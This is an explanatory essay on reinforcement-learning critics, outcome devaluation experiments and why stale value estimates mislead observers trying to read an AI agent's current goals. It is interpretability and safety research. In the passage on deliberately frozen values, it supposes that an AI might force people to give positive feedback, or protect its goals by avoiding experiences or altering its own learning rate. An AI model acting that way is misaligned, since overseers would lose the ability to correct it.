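# Outdated critic values as a source of error in inferring an AI agent's current goals

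## Critics, stored values and the outcome devaluation test

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. Many of these agents contain a critic, a learned component that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, action or thought. Because the estimate comes from past learning, it can stay the same when the rewards, the agent's needs or its knowledge change. Some writers on AI safety have proposed treating such estimates as evidence of what the agent is trying to get. An observer who does this may credit the agent with a goal it no longer pursues, or miss one that it has acquired.

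A version of this problem occurs in animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after the food has become repellent to it. Psychologists use an experiment called outcome devaluation to test whether a behaviour depends on its outcome's current value or only on the outcome's value during learning.

### Reward, policy and critic

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. A designer might give a maze-running program 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. For a hungry rat, food serves as the reward. The policy is the part of the agent that selects an action based on the current situation, called a state. Delayed rewards make a good policy hard to learn. A wrong turn at the start of a maze brings no immediate penalty, and the reward the agent misses because of it would have come much later.

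A value function deals with the delay. It assigns to every state the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. A state can have a high value but no reward of its own, like the last corner before the exit. The critic is the component that learns this function. Some critics estimate the value of taking a particular action in a state, so that actions can be compared directly.

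In an actor-critic agent, the policy is called the actor, and the critic is used to train it. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) point out in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, a chapter on how the brain selects actions, that only the policy ultimately determines the decisions. An engineer could therefore delete the critic after training without changing the agent's choices. Other agents have no separate actor. They compare the values of the available actions and choose the action with the highest value, so an error in the values can directly cause an error in behaviour.

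### The temporal-difference update

A critic could learn by waiting until the end of each episode and adding up the rewards. The more common method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's current estimates for the two states, γ is again the discount factor, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left. The expression in brackets is the prediction error. It subtracts the old estimate, V(s), from a newer one, the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state. Drummond and Niv explain in their primer, *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, that the value goes up if things turned out better than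 expected and down if they turned out worse. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. In an actor-critic agent, the same error also trains the actor, which becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a positive error.

For example, suppose that on every trial a rat, or a program in the same position, passes through two states. In the lever state, pressing a lever leads to the pellet state, where eating a food pellet gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Both states start with a value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the press brings no reward and leads to a state with a value of 0, so the value of the lever state stays at 0. Eating the pellet then raises the value of the pellet state to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a state with a value of 0.5, so the value of the lever state rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5.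 The value of the pellet state then rises to 0.75. After many trials, the pellet state's value settles at 1 and the lever state's at 0.9. Value has spread back from the food to the lever, one step at a time, although pressing the lever never brings a reward directly.

### Consulting a value and predicting a consequence

After this training the critic holds the number 0.9 for the lever state, with no record that the reward was pellets. The number would be the same if the lever had delivered sugar water or warmth, as long as the reward had been the same size. This is the central point of Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, the paper that applied reinforcement-learning theory to the devaluation experiments. They use "caching" to mean attaching to a situation or action a single number that sums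 up its long-run future reward, and they describe such values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". A cached value, or stored value, is an estimate that the agent saved from earlier learning and does not recompute when it uses it.

The agent also can't correct a stored value by separating it into individual rewards. Drummond and Niv explain that a stored value is an expected sum of future rewards, and that the agent keeps only the sum. If a lever leads to a pellet and then to a drink, and the drink goes bad, the agent has no record of how much of the total came from the drink. It has to act again and experience the bad drink before prediction errors can lower the value.

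An agent that chooses by stored values, or by stored tendencies to act, is model-free. A model-based agent keeps a description of how its world works and uses it to predict the consequences of each action when it chooses. In their chapter, Daw and colleagues divide this world model into three parts. These are the transitions (the chances that an action in one state leads to another state), the outcomes found in each state, and the utility of each outcome, meaning its current desirability, which for food depends on hunger. Standard reinforcement learning merges outcomes and utilities into one reward function. Separating them makes it easy to see what happens when a food loses its appeal. Its utility changes, and so does every prediction that depends on it. Without touching the lever again, the model-based rat can work out that pressing it leads to a pellet now worth 0, so the press is also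 worth 0.

Drummond and Niv give the everyday example of a driver who hears that the usual road home is blocked. A model-based driver takes another route at once, while a model-free driver has to reach the blockage before the value of the usual turn begins to fall.

In model-based choice, the possible futures branch at every step, so searching them all soon becomes impractical. An agent can follow only some branches, fall back on stored values, or search a few steps ahead and use a stored value to stand in for everything beyond. According to Drummond and Niv, strong chess players work roughly like this: in the middle of a game they plan only a little way ahead and rely on a sense of which positions are good, and near the end they calculate the lines in full. Model-based choice and reliance on stored values are therefore two ends of a range, and an agent with a detailed world model can still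 depend on stored values at the point where its search stops.

### Outcome devaluation

A devaluation experiment has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses without delivering any food. A rat that predicts the consequences of pressing should press less, while a rat that relies on a stored value should press as before, because it has not pressed the lever since the food changed and so has had no prediction error to correct that value.

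The classic demonstration is by Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in detail in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then withdrew the lever and paired one kind with stomach illness until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. When the lever returned, the rats that now refused the earned pellet pressed less than the others. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups had been ill and had lost a food they used to eat. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now refused. The rats must have learned which pellet the lever delivered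 and used that knowledge to guide their pressing.

The experimenter withholds food at the test because delivering it would give a model-free rat the chance to learn. Each press would produce a repellent pellet and a negative prediction error, so pressing would soon fall whether the rat was model-free or model-based. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested rats both without and with the reward. The thirsty rats had learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, a lever press and a chain pull, to get a sugar solution. Eight rats received an illness-inducing injection straight after drinking it, and eight received the injection six hours later, too late for the illness to devalue the sugar. When no sugar was available, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action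 less than the other rats did but performed the first action just as often. When they could later earn the sugar again, they quickly cut back on both actions. The rewarded test alone would have given the experimenters little reason to think that the first action was any less sensitive to devaluation than the second.

Withholding food during the test makes rats press less over time, whether or not the food has been devalued. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose food was devalued with a control group that takes the same unrewarded test but whose food was not, and use the difference in pressing between the groups as evidence.

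### Moderate and heavy training

Whether the gap appears depends on how much the animals trained. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 study in which Adams followed up the 1981 result with rats that had made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewarded presses but not in those with 500. Psychologists call behaviour that responds to devaluation goal-directed and behaviour that does not habitual, though what persistence after devaluation shows is disputed.

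In their paper on uncertainty, Daw and colleagues explain the shift by supposing that the brain runs a model-based and a model-free system side by side and, for each action, uses the one whose estimate is less uncertain. Early in training this is usually the model-based system, because a single observation of food immediately changes its predictions for every state that leads there. The stored value changes more slowly, just as the lever state in the example above was still at 0 after the first pellet. With long training the stored value becomes reliable, while the model-based estimate still picks up some error with each step it looks ahead. For an action some way from the food, such as pressing the lever, the stored value eventually becomes the less uncertain of the two. For an action right next to the food, such as reaching into the tray, the model-based estimate can remain less uncertain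 indefinitely. Consistent with this, heavily trained rats in some experiments kept pressing the lever for a devalued food while visiting the tray less.

Brain lesions give the theory some independent support. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after heavy training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex lose that sensitivity even after moderate training. The simulations were meant to explain a qualitative pattern, not to fit the animals' response rates closely.

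In many studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, so 500 presses should not be treated as a threshold. The schedule of rewards also matters. The experiments before 1981 had found no effect of devaluation, and Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the experiments' interval schedules, in which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson had given every press a fixed chance of producing a pellet.

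Having a choice during training also affects sensitivity to devaluation, in children as well as rats. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch two butterfly icons on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. They then made one cartoon dull by showing its three clips five times over. Children who had trained with both icons on the screen then favoured the icon for the other cartoon. Those who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference, although they had seen about as many clips of each cartoon. A failure to respond to devaluation therefore applies to one action after one kind of training, and it would be rash to treat it as a general trait of the animal or child.

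### Valence in brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies much of this machinery to "brain-like AGI", by which he means an artificial general intelligence, not yet built, that learns and thinks on principles similar to those of the human brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, with innate drives such as hunger as its reward function, and that programmers who copied the design would have to write their own reward function. The learned value signal is valence, which Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, illustrates with the thought of opening the window: if the thought has positive valence, one gets up and opens it; if it has negative valence, another thought replaces it. Byrnes warns in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* against the intuition that valence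 belongs to things in the world rather than to thoughts. Someone who has eaten a wonderful cake comes to give positive valence to the concept of eating it, and then to plans that involve the concept, such as ringing the bakery. A learned number tied to the concept of an outcome thus steers planning towards that outcome, which makes it an obvious place to look for such a system's goals.

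## The argument from a critic's value to a current goal

Byrnes has suggested reading a brain-like system's goals directly from these values. In his design, learned components score every thought the system has, and a programmer could watch the scores while the system runs. He calls this "ersatz interpretability". The scores are a limited substitute for working out what a trained network is doing internally, since they cover only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a plan is likely to end in eating something, but the programmer can read them without decoding the plan. A designer could also train a separate value estimate for each of the system's drives, such as curiosity and a drive to help people. The estimates would then show which drive makes a plan attractive, even if the plan is many steps away from anything the drive rewards. Byrnes thinks this would work in any actor-critic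 agent whose critic is divided this way, though he treats its reliability in very powerful systems as an open question.

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd (2023) hopes for a critic with a "clear readout", which he explains as "I'll pursue what I'm currently thinking about, as a goal", with a priority between 0 and 1. Developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, read the priority, and raise it if it was too low.

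Researchers have good reason to look at the critic, because its designers know where it is and what they trained it to output, which is more than a researcher knows about an ordinary neuron. The critic could also reveal goals that the agent's behaviour has not yet shown. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives the example of wanting to visit Paris without ever having gone. A record of his past trips would not show that desire, but the desire may well affect where he goes next.

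### Editing one feature of a game

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) made the most detailed recent attempt to read a critic this way, in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, to train an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for every point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for every point it loses. They froze a copy of the network saved after 10 billion steps of play and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then edited one or two features of a recorded game state, left everything else unchanged, and measured how the critic's estimate changed. For each test, they specified how the estimates should be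 ranked if the critic had learned a particular rule of the game, and counted how often the estimates matched that ranking.

The agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond of an episode and made four versions of each, with and without the pickaxe and with and without the diamond. The critic's value estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.6% of cases. If the critic had linked reward only to the sight of a diamond, removing the pickaxe should have made little difference to the estimate.

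For thirst, they used 9,473 states with water in view, each taken five steps before the agent's drink level rose. They set health to 2 or 9 and the drink level to 0 or 9, and either kept the water or replaced it with grass. The difference between the estimates with and without water gives the value of having water nearby. In 82.3% of states, this difference was positive and was largest when both health and the drink level were low. The figure for food was 83.2%.

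In the last test, the researchers took an early and a late state from each episode and swapped their inventories, the lists of tools and materials the agent carries. In 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes. Their explanation is that each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so the critic learned to use a full inventory as a sign that little reward is left.

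The critic has clearly learned much about what leads to reward in this game, although all the tests use a single training run. The thirst result comes closest to showing a current goal, since the critic values water more when the agent needs it more. But the drink level is part of the critic's input, and the agent found water during training both when thirsty and when not, so the critic could learn a suitable estimate for each case in advance. A devaluation experiment is harder to pass, because the outcome loses its worth in a way that earlier training on the action did not cover.

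### Four premises

Suppose an observer takes a value readout, a number from the critic, for some outcome and finds that it is high. The observer concludes that the outcome is a current goal of the agent. A current goal is an outcome that the agent would now work to bring about, under a stated amount of deliberation and experience. Working to bring it about means more than doing something that usually leads there. The agent's choice has to depend on the outcome, so that it would act differently if the action no longer led to it. The conclusion needs four premises:

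1. The readout measures the critic's estimate for that outcome.
2. The estimate fits present rewards, needs and knowledge.
3. The estimate governs what the agent does.
4. The estimate is high because the outcome is an end for the agent, and not only a means to something else.

Naderi and colleagues had nearly ideal conditions because they could edit the exact input to their critic. Even so, when they removed a diamond they had to replace it with something, and they chose stone, which the agent can also mine. The fall in the estimate therefore reflects the value of a diamond compared with stone, rather than with nothing. The problem would be worse in a system that evaluates thoughts. Prompting such a system with the word "cake" might produce its estimate for eating a cake, baking one, or watching someone else eat one. Herd accepts that developers would still have to find or evoke the right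 representation before the readout meant anything.

**Whether the estimate is up to date.** If Crafter stopped rewarding diamonds, the game would look the same and the frozen network would receive the same inputs, so the diamond test would still give 95.6%. But the critic's value would be stale, meaning that it no longer matched the value computed from present rewards, needs and knowledge. The test's success rate shows that the critic learned the rule but can't establish that the rule still holds.

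The critic's estimate can also be wrong for current conditions when no rule has changed. Late in an episode, the agent has usually collected the one-time rewards for its basic tools. Giving it an inventory from early in the episode raises the estimate, even though those rewards are no longer available. Naderi and colleagues warn that in a more consequential agent, such an over-weighted shortcut could lead the critic to misjudge some situations. They recommend editing tests partly to find these shortcuts.

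A PPO agent no longer uses its critic after training, so a high estimate for diamonds does not guarantee that the agent will mine them. Herd makes a similar exception for people acting out of habit, who may not use the critic until the action is over, if at all.

The Crafter agent's habit of entering lava shows how easy it is to read too much into a match between values and behaviour. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas a slow death from thirst or hunger reduces reward along the way. Of the recorded episodes, 69% ended in lava, and the critic's estimate was negative just before the agent entered it in 71.8% of cases. Naderi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent quits when it has little left to gain. They may be right, but the actor took the fatal step, and the critic could have contributed only by shaping the actor during training. A second agent, trained with a penalty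 of 2 for dying, did not end its episodes this way. This is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether one could have predicted the behaviour from the critic.

A high value doesn't show that a state is an end, because a stepping stone can also have a high value, like the last corner before a maze's exit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when someone confuses value with reward. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

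Their mathematical example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, the agent can try to move on and succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving.

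Take M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A full round then lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. The value of each state, measured as the extra reward the agent can expect from starting there and not in the common state, is as follows:

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

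An observer who had only the right-hand column would think that the agent wanted the instrumental goal nearly as much as the terminal one, although the reward for being there is negative. Suppose someone builds a second agent and uses these values as its rewards. It would get 16.8 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 per step for going round. It will therefore stay, and under the original rewards it will get −1 per step, the worst possible average.

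A small amount of confusion can be enough. Marklund and colleagues consider a mistaken reward r̂ that, apart from scale and a constant, mixes the true reward r with the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

They prove that for any fixed β above 0, an agent that maximises r̂ ends up stuck at the instrumental goal once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how the confusion can arise. Suppose people compare single steps and take into account where each step leads, but a standard method of learning rewards from their choices assumes that they care only about the immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method then recovers the value function, plus a constant, instead of the reward.

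These theorems concern rewards learned from people, and the severe result requires an environment where the agent can rarely revisit the best state but can linger at a stepping stone. The confusion still carries over easily to critics, because a critic outputs value by design, so an observer can go wrong even without a faulty learning method. Herd more or less concedes this. He expects a powerful critic to give high values to useful subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program, and suspects that these subgoals and what we usually call values lie on a continuum.

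One way to tell a means from an end is to remove the end and see whether the agent still values the means. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who chooses to get vaccinated, and of an AI that infers from this that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If the disease disappeared, she would presumably stop getting vaccinated. The same test can fail on a critic's readout because the stored values may be out of date. The vaccine's stored value could stay high after the disease had gone, and the means would then look exactly like an end.

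### At once, after deliberation and after experience

A definition of an agent's current goal has to specify the amount of deliberation and experience, because the goal identified can change with either. A hypothetical household robot considers possible plans and carries out the one its critic rates highest. In training, serving coffee brought it reward, so the thought of serving coffee has a high value. Its owner has now given up coffee and told the robot so.

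- **At once.** The robot considers serving coffee, the critic's estimate is high, and the robot starts the machine. Serving coffee is its goal in this sense, and the readout is accurate.
- **After deliberation.** With more time, the robot follows the plan a step further and predicts a full cup going cold on the table. The critic gives that thought a low value, so the robot makes tea. The value stored for serving coffee hasn't changed, and it now overstates the goal, meaning that it is higher than the robot's pursuit of the outcome warrants.
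- **After experiencing the changed outcome.** The robot serves coffee a few times, earns nothing, and the stored value itself falls.

Deliberation and experience both turn this robot away from coffee, but they can also have opposite effects. A commenter on Herd's post objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system if he took it, yet it would be wrong to say he prefers heroin. Herd replied that when he thinks about heroin, he also thinks about withdrawal and a ruined life, to which his critic gives very negative values. They disagreed about how much of the aversion is in the critic and how much is in the actor. Either way, the commenter's current goal is to avoid heroin, even after careful thought, but seeking it might become his goal after he experiences it. An observer who reports only that he "wants" or "doesn't want" heroin leaves out this difference between his current goal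 and the one he might have after experience.

Much of the apparent conflict between a readout and a behavioural test could come from comparing different versions of the goal. A readout may agree with a test that gives the agent no time to think but conflict with one that gives it more time.

### Values left out of date on purpose

A stale value can be badly out of line with the reward function and still correctly indicate what the agent will pursue, if the critic itself selects the plans. Suppose the robot's designers switch its reward from coffee to tea but also turn off updates to its critic. If the robot has only a moment to think, it will keep choosing coffee. An observer who relies on the critic's stale high value for coffee will predict this correctly, while one who reasons from the new reward function will wrongly predict tea. Such a prediction doesn't require the premise that the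 estimate is up to date, but it depends more heavily on the premise that the estimate governs action, which must be true of the particular plans in question.

Byrnes gives reasons why someone might deliberately halt the updates. He describes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI. One improves its picture of the world, as when a person learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other adjusts its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. It is temporal-difference learning or something like it, and the longer it runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function. Byrnes expects the reward function to have flaws, and he thinks a close match would then be dangerous. For example, a system rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to force people to give it. He calls too much of this adjustment over-sculpting and too little under-sculpting.

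Programmers could limit the updates to the critic. In one plan that Byrnes discusses, they find the concept of human flourishing in the system, set its value very high in the critic, and prevent later learning from lowering it. An agent could also protect its own desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his reward system has never taught him to want them. A capable AI might similarly avoid experiences that would change its goals, or alter its own learning rate. Byrnes expects systems that care about the distant future to do this by default, though not inevitably, because an agent whose desires change is less likely to achieve what it wants now.

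A third possibility is to allow some updates only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion partly works this way. When other people are physically present, we learn what compassion responds to, and we don't unlearn it when they are out of sight.

Halting updates has its own dangers, and Byrnes offers no solution to them. One is very important for anyone reading a critic, because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the system learns more about the world. The value attached to "human flourishing" could stay fixed at its maximum while the system's idea of flourishing drifted into something its designers would not recognise. Someone relying on that value would miss the change in the system's goal.

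### Which present systems have a critic

Game-playing agents often have a critic. Herd points to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and to the AlphaZero family of board-game programs. AlphaZero fits the argument much better than an agent whose critic only helps with training, because it also uses its value estimates while it searches for a move.

Whether a language model has a critic depends on how it was trained. Early systems trained on human feedback mostly used PPO, which includes a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, so it needs no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that open-source developers largely gave up critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Direct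 preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, doesn't need an explicit reinforcement-learning phase, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. A model trained only with GRPO or DPO has no critic to read.

Researchers have started using critics again for long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of compute. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few attempts, and that GRPO needed larger batches to catch up as tasks became longer and more complex. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a trained critic that was used to train the open model GLM-5.2. The method updates the critic twice for every policy update, because the critic could not keep up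 with only one. A critic can therefore lag behind the agent it evaluates even during training.

An observer would also learn less from these critics than Byrnes and Herd hope. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent that works at a computer's command line, uses a critic as large as the agent. The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, so the critic predicts the final score from the work so far. These predictions are useful for spotting an attempt that is going badly, but they are little guide to what the agent would pursue if left to itself. Some critics also have information that the agent lacks. Wei and colleagues gave theirs the reference answers to mathematics problems and the hidden tests for command-line tasks. If such a critic's estimate drops when the agent makes a mistake, the agent may not have detected the mistake, and it would be odd to call the estimate the agent's own evaluation.

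Similarly, in robotics, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in *π∗0.6* to fold laundry and make espresso, using a separate value network that predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The network's output, plotted over time, drops where the robot makes a mistake. Because the command is one of the network's inputs, the observer already knows the goal and learns only how well the robot is doing. *PF-RL* (2026) also uses values that depend on a given goal. In its tests on four tasks, stretches in which the robot advanced had the highest median scores, though some scored near zero or below.

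Researchers have also looked for values inside language models. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces the large separate critic with a small component that estimates value from the model's internal activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses no critic. It fits a value for each state to the model's internal activity so that the values predict the actions the model took. Because the values are fitted to those actions, matching them is weak evidence that the values govern the model's behaviour. The values would have to predict new choices to be convincing. The method also fits separate values to the activity before and after the model reasons, so an observer trying to infer the model's current goal could compare what it seems to favour before and after deliberation.

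## How a stored value falls out of date

Temporal-difference learning passes value back one state at a time, so a changed outcome affects the stored values of earlier states slowly, and only along paths that the agent takes. In the meantime, the critic holds new values for some states and old values for others.

In a small example, an agent can go left or right from a start state S. The left path runs through A1 and A2 to outcome X, which gives a reward of 4. The right path runs through B1 and B2 to outcome Y, which gives a reward of 2. No other step gives a reward, both outcomes end the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After long training, an observer would read these values from the critic: 4 for A2, 3.6 for A1, 2 for B2, 1.8 for B1, and, for the two actions at S, 3.24 for left and 1.62 for right. All six values are correct, and the agent goes left.

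The reward for X now drops to 1. The agent experiences the change only from A2, where an experimenter places it repeatedly until the value of A2 falls to 1. No other value changes, because the agent has left no other state. The value of A1 is still 3.6 when it should now be 0.9, and the value of left is still 3.24 when it should be 0.81.

The rewards come from *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a test of how quickly an agent adapts to a local change. The agent learns to reach two goals at opposite ends of a space. The reward for one goal then falls from 4 to 1, while the reward for the other stays at 2. The agent first encounters this change while confined to a small area beside the altered goal.

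### One step of lookahead or two

Suppose the agent has a model of where each action leads. If it looks one step ahead, it predicts that left leads to A1, which the critic values at 3.6, so left is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. Right is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, so the agent goes left. If it looks two steps ahead, it uses the critic's value for A2 instead, and left is worth only 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Right is still worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent goes right. Both cases use the same critic, with the same stale value for A1. An observer relying on that value would correctly predict the choice of the agent that looks one step ahead but overestimate how much the other agent will pursue X.

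Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe this mixture of planning and stored values as "plan-until-habit". With k steps of planning, the calculation is:

value of a plan = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

In a test of this idea, 30 people played a game with three stages. Each choice usually led to one state and sometimes to another, and a reward stayed in one of four final states for a few rounds before moving. Someone who plans to the end will aim for the final state that just held the reward. Someone who plans one step and then relies on stored values will aim for the intermediate state that came before the reward, even if that state usually leads elsewhere. Half the players had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed the two strategies,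 but the hurried players relied more on one-step planning, and so more on stored values.

Looking further ahead helps partly because of discounting. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the standard result that if no stored value is wrong by more than ε, looking D steps ahead with an accurate model leaves an error of less than γᴰε. The largest error in the example is 2.7, at A1, so looking two steps ahead guarantees only an error below 2.19. The actual error is zero because the search reaches a state whose value the agent has already corrected. Reaching such a state matters more than discounting, especially when γ is close to 1. With a γ of 0.99, the bound after ten steps is still about 90% of ε. If the agent had not visited A2 since the change, the stored value there would be 4, and the agent would still go left after looking two steps ahead.

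In a simple grid version of their test, van Seijen and colleagues scored agents by counting training steps, weighted by the share of test runs in which the agent failed to reach the goal that was now better, so lower scores are better. An agent that learned a model and planned with it thoroughly scored zero. One that learned the same kind of model but made only one value update per step scored about 1,700, and Q-learning, a standard model-free method, scored about 39,500.

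Looking further ahead can also introduce errors. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) derives a bound in which the stored value's error shrinks with depth while the model's errors accumulate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, and found that in Go its predicted values became less accurate the further ahead it looked. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level, probably because its search averages over many positions and the errors partly cancel. Errors from stale values would not cancel so easily, because when X loses value, the outdated values of all the states leading to it are too high.

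### Four more passes, or none

Suppose the agent has no model and compares the two stored values at S. It goes left and now walks the whole path. On each pass, it updates the stored values of left, A1 and A2, in that order, with a learning rate α of 0.5.

| Full passes completed | Left (at S) | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.24 | 1 |
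| 4 | 1.57 | 1.07 | 1 |

The first pass does nothing to the value of left, because A1 still reads 3.6 when the agent gets there. Daw and colleagues attribute this kind of delay to "bootstrapping", the use of the next state's stored value in place of the rewards that will actually follow. Only after the fourth pass does left fall below the 1.62 stored for right. (An agent that looks one step ahead and reads A1 directly would switch after two passes.)

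Even then the critic is not correct. Once the agent prefers right, it stops visiting the left path, so the value of left stops updating and stays at 1.57, nearly twice the correct 0.81.

Stored values can also be too low. In a separate run, all the values again start out correct, X still gives a reward of 4, and Y's reward rises from 2 to 6. The agent encounters the change only from B2, so the stored value of B2 rises to 6 while that of B1 stays at 1.8, when it should be 5.4. An agent that looks two steps ahead now goes right, because 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 is more than the 3.24 for X. An observer who relied on the stored value of B1 would badly understate how much the agent wants Y.

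A stored value that is too low can stay wrong much longer than one that is too high. An agent that overvalues the left path keeps taking it and so discovers the mistake. But if it undervalues the right path, it goes left, receives the 4 it expected, and has no prediction error to learn from. Unless the agent sometimes tries actions that look worse, B1 can stay at 1.8 indefinitely.

### A recovered reward that does not exist

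An observer might try to work back from the values to the rewards. This is a sensible response to the problem that a stepping stone can have a high value without being an end in itself. In the example each step has a single, certain result, and in a critic that has finished learning, V(s) = r + γV(s′). The reward for a step is therefore

r = V(s) − γV(s′)

Before X changed, the formula gave the correct rewards, with 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0 for the step from A1 to A2 and 4 for the step from A2 to X. Researchers use versions of this formula in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) fitted a value function to an expert's demonstrations, converted it into rewards, and found that these correlated strongly with the true rewards. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*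 (2026) uses the same subtraction.

With the half-updated critic, the formula gives 3.6 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 for the step from A1 to A2, although that step has no reward. The formula gives only 1 for reaching X, so the observer would conclude that the agent cares more about getting from A1 to A2, which is not one of its goals, than about reaching X. In the run where Y rose to 6, the formula gives 1.8 − 0.9 × 6 = −3.6 for the step from B1 to B2, as if the agent disliked approaching the best outcome available.

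The recovered rewards fit the stored values exactly, so checking them against each other won't reveal the error. The false 2.7 and the true 1, discounted back to S, come to 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.24, the value stored for left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this happens because any value function defines some reward for which it would be correct. The formula returns the true reward only if the value function is the right one for that reward. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function. This removes one source of ambiguity but doesn't help if the value function is out of date.

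The false reward is the agent's next prediction error with the sign reversed. When the agent next walks from A1 to A2, the error will be 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 3.6 = −2.7. In general, the formula gives the true reward minus the expected prediction error, so the false part disappears as the agent learns. After one full pass, the formula gives 1.35 for the step from A1 to A2 and about 1.22 for the step from S to A1. After four passes, it gives 0.17 and 0.61. A real reward would not shrink or move towards the start. An observer who can take several readings while the agent is learning could use this difference to identify a false reward, but one with a single copy of the critic could not.

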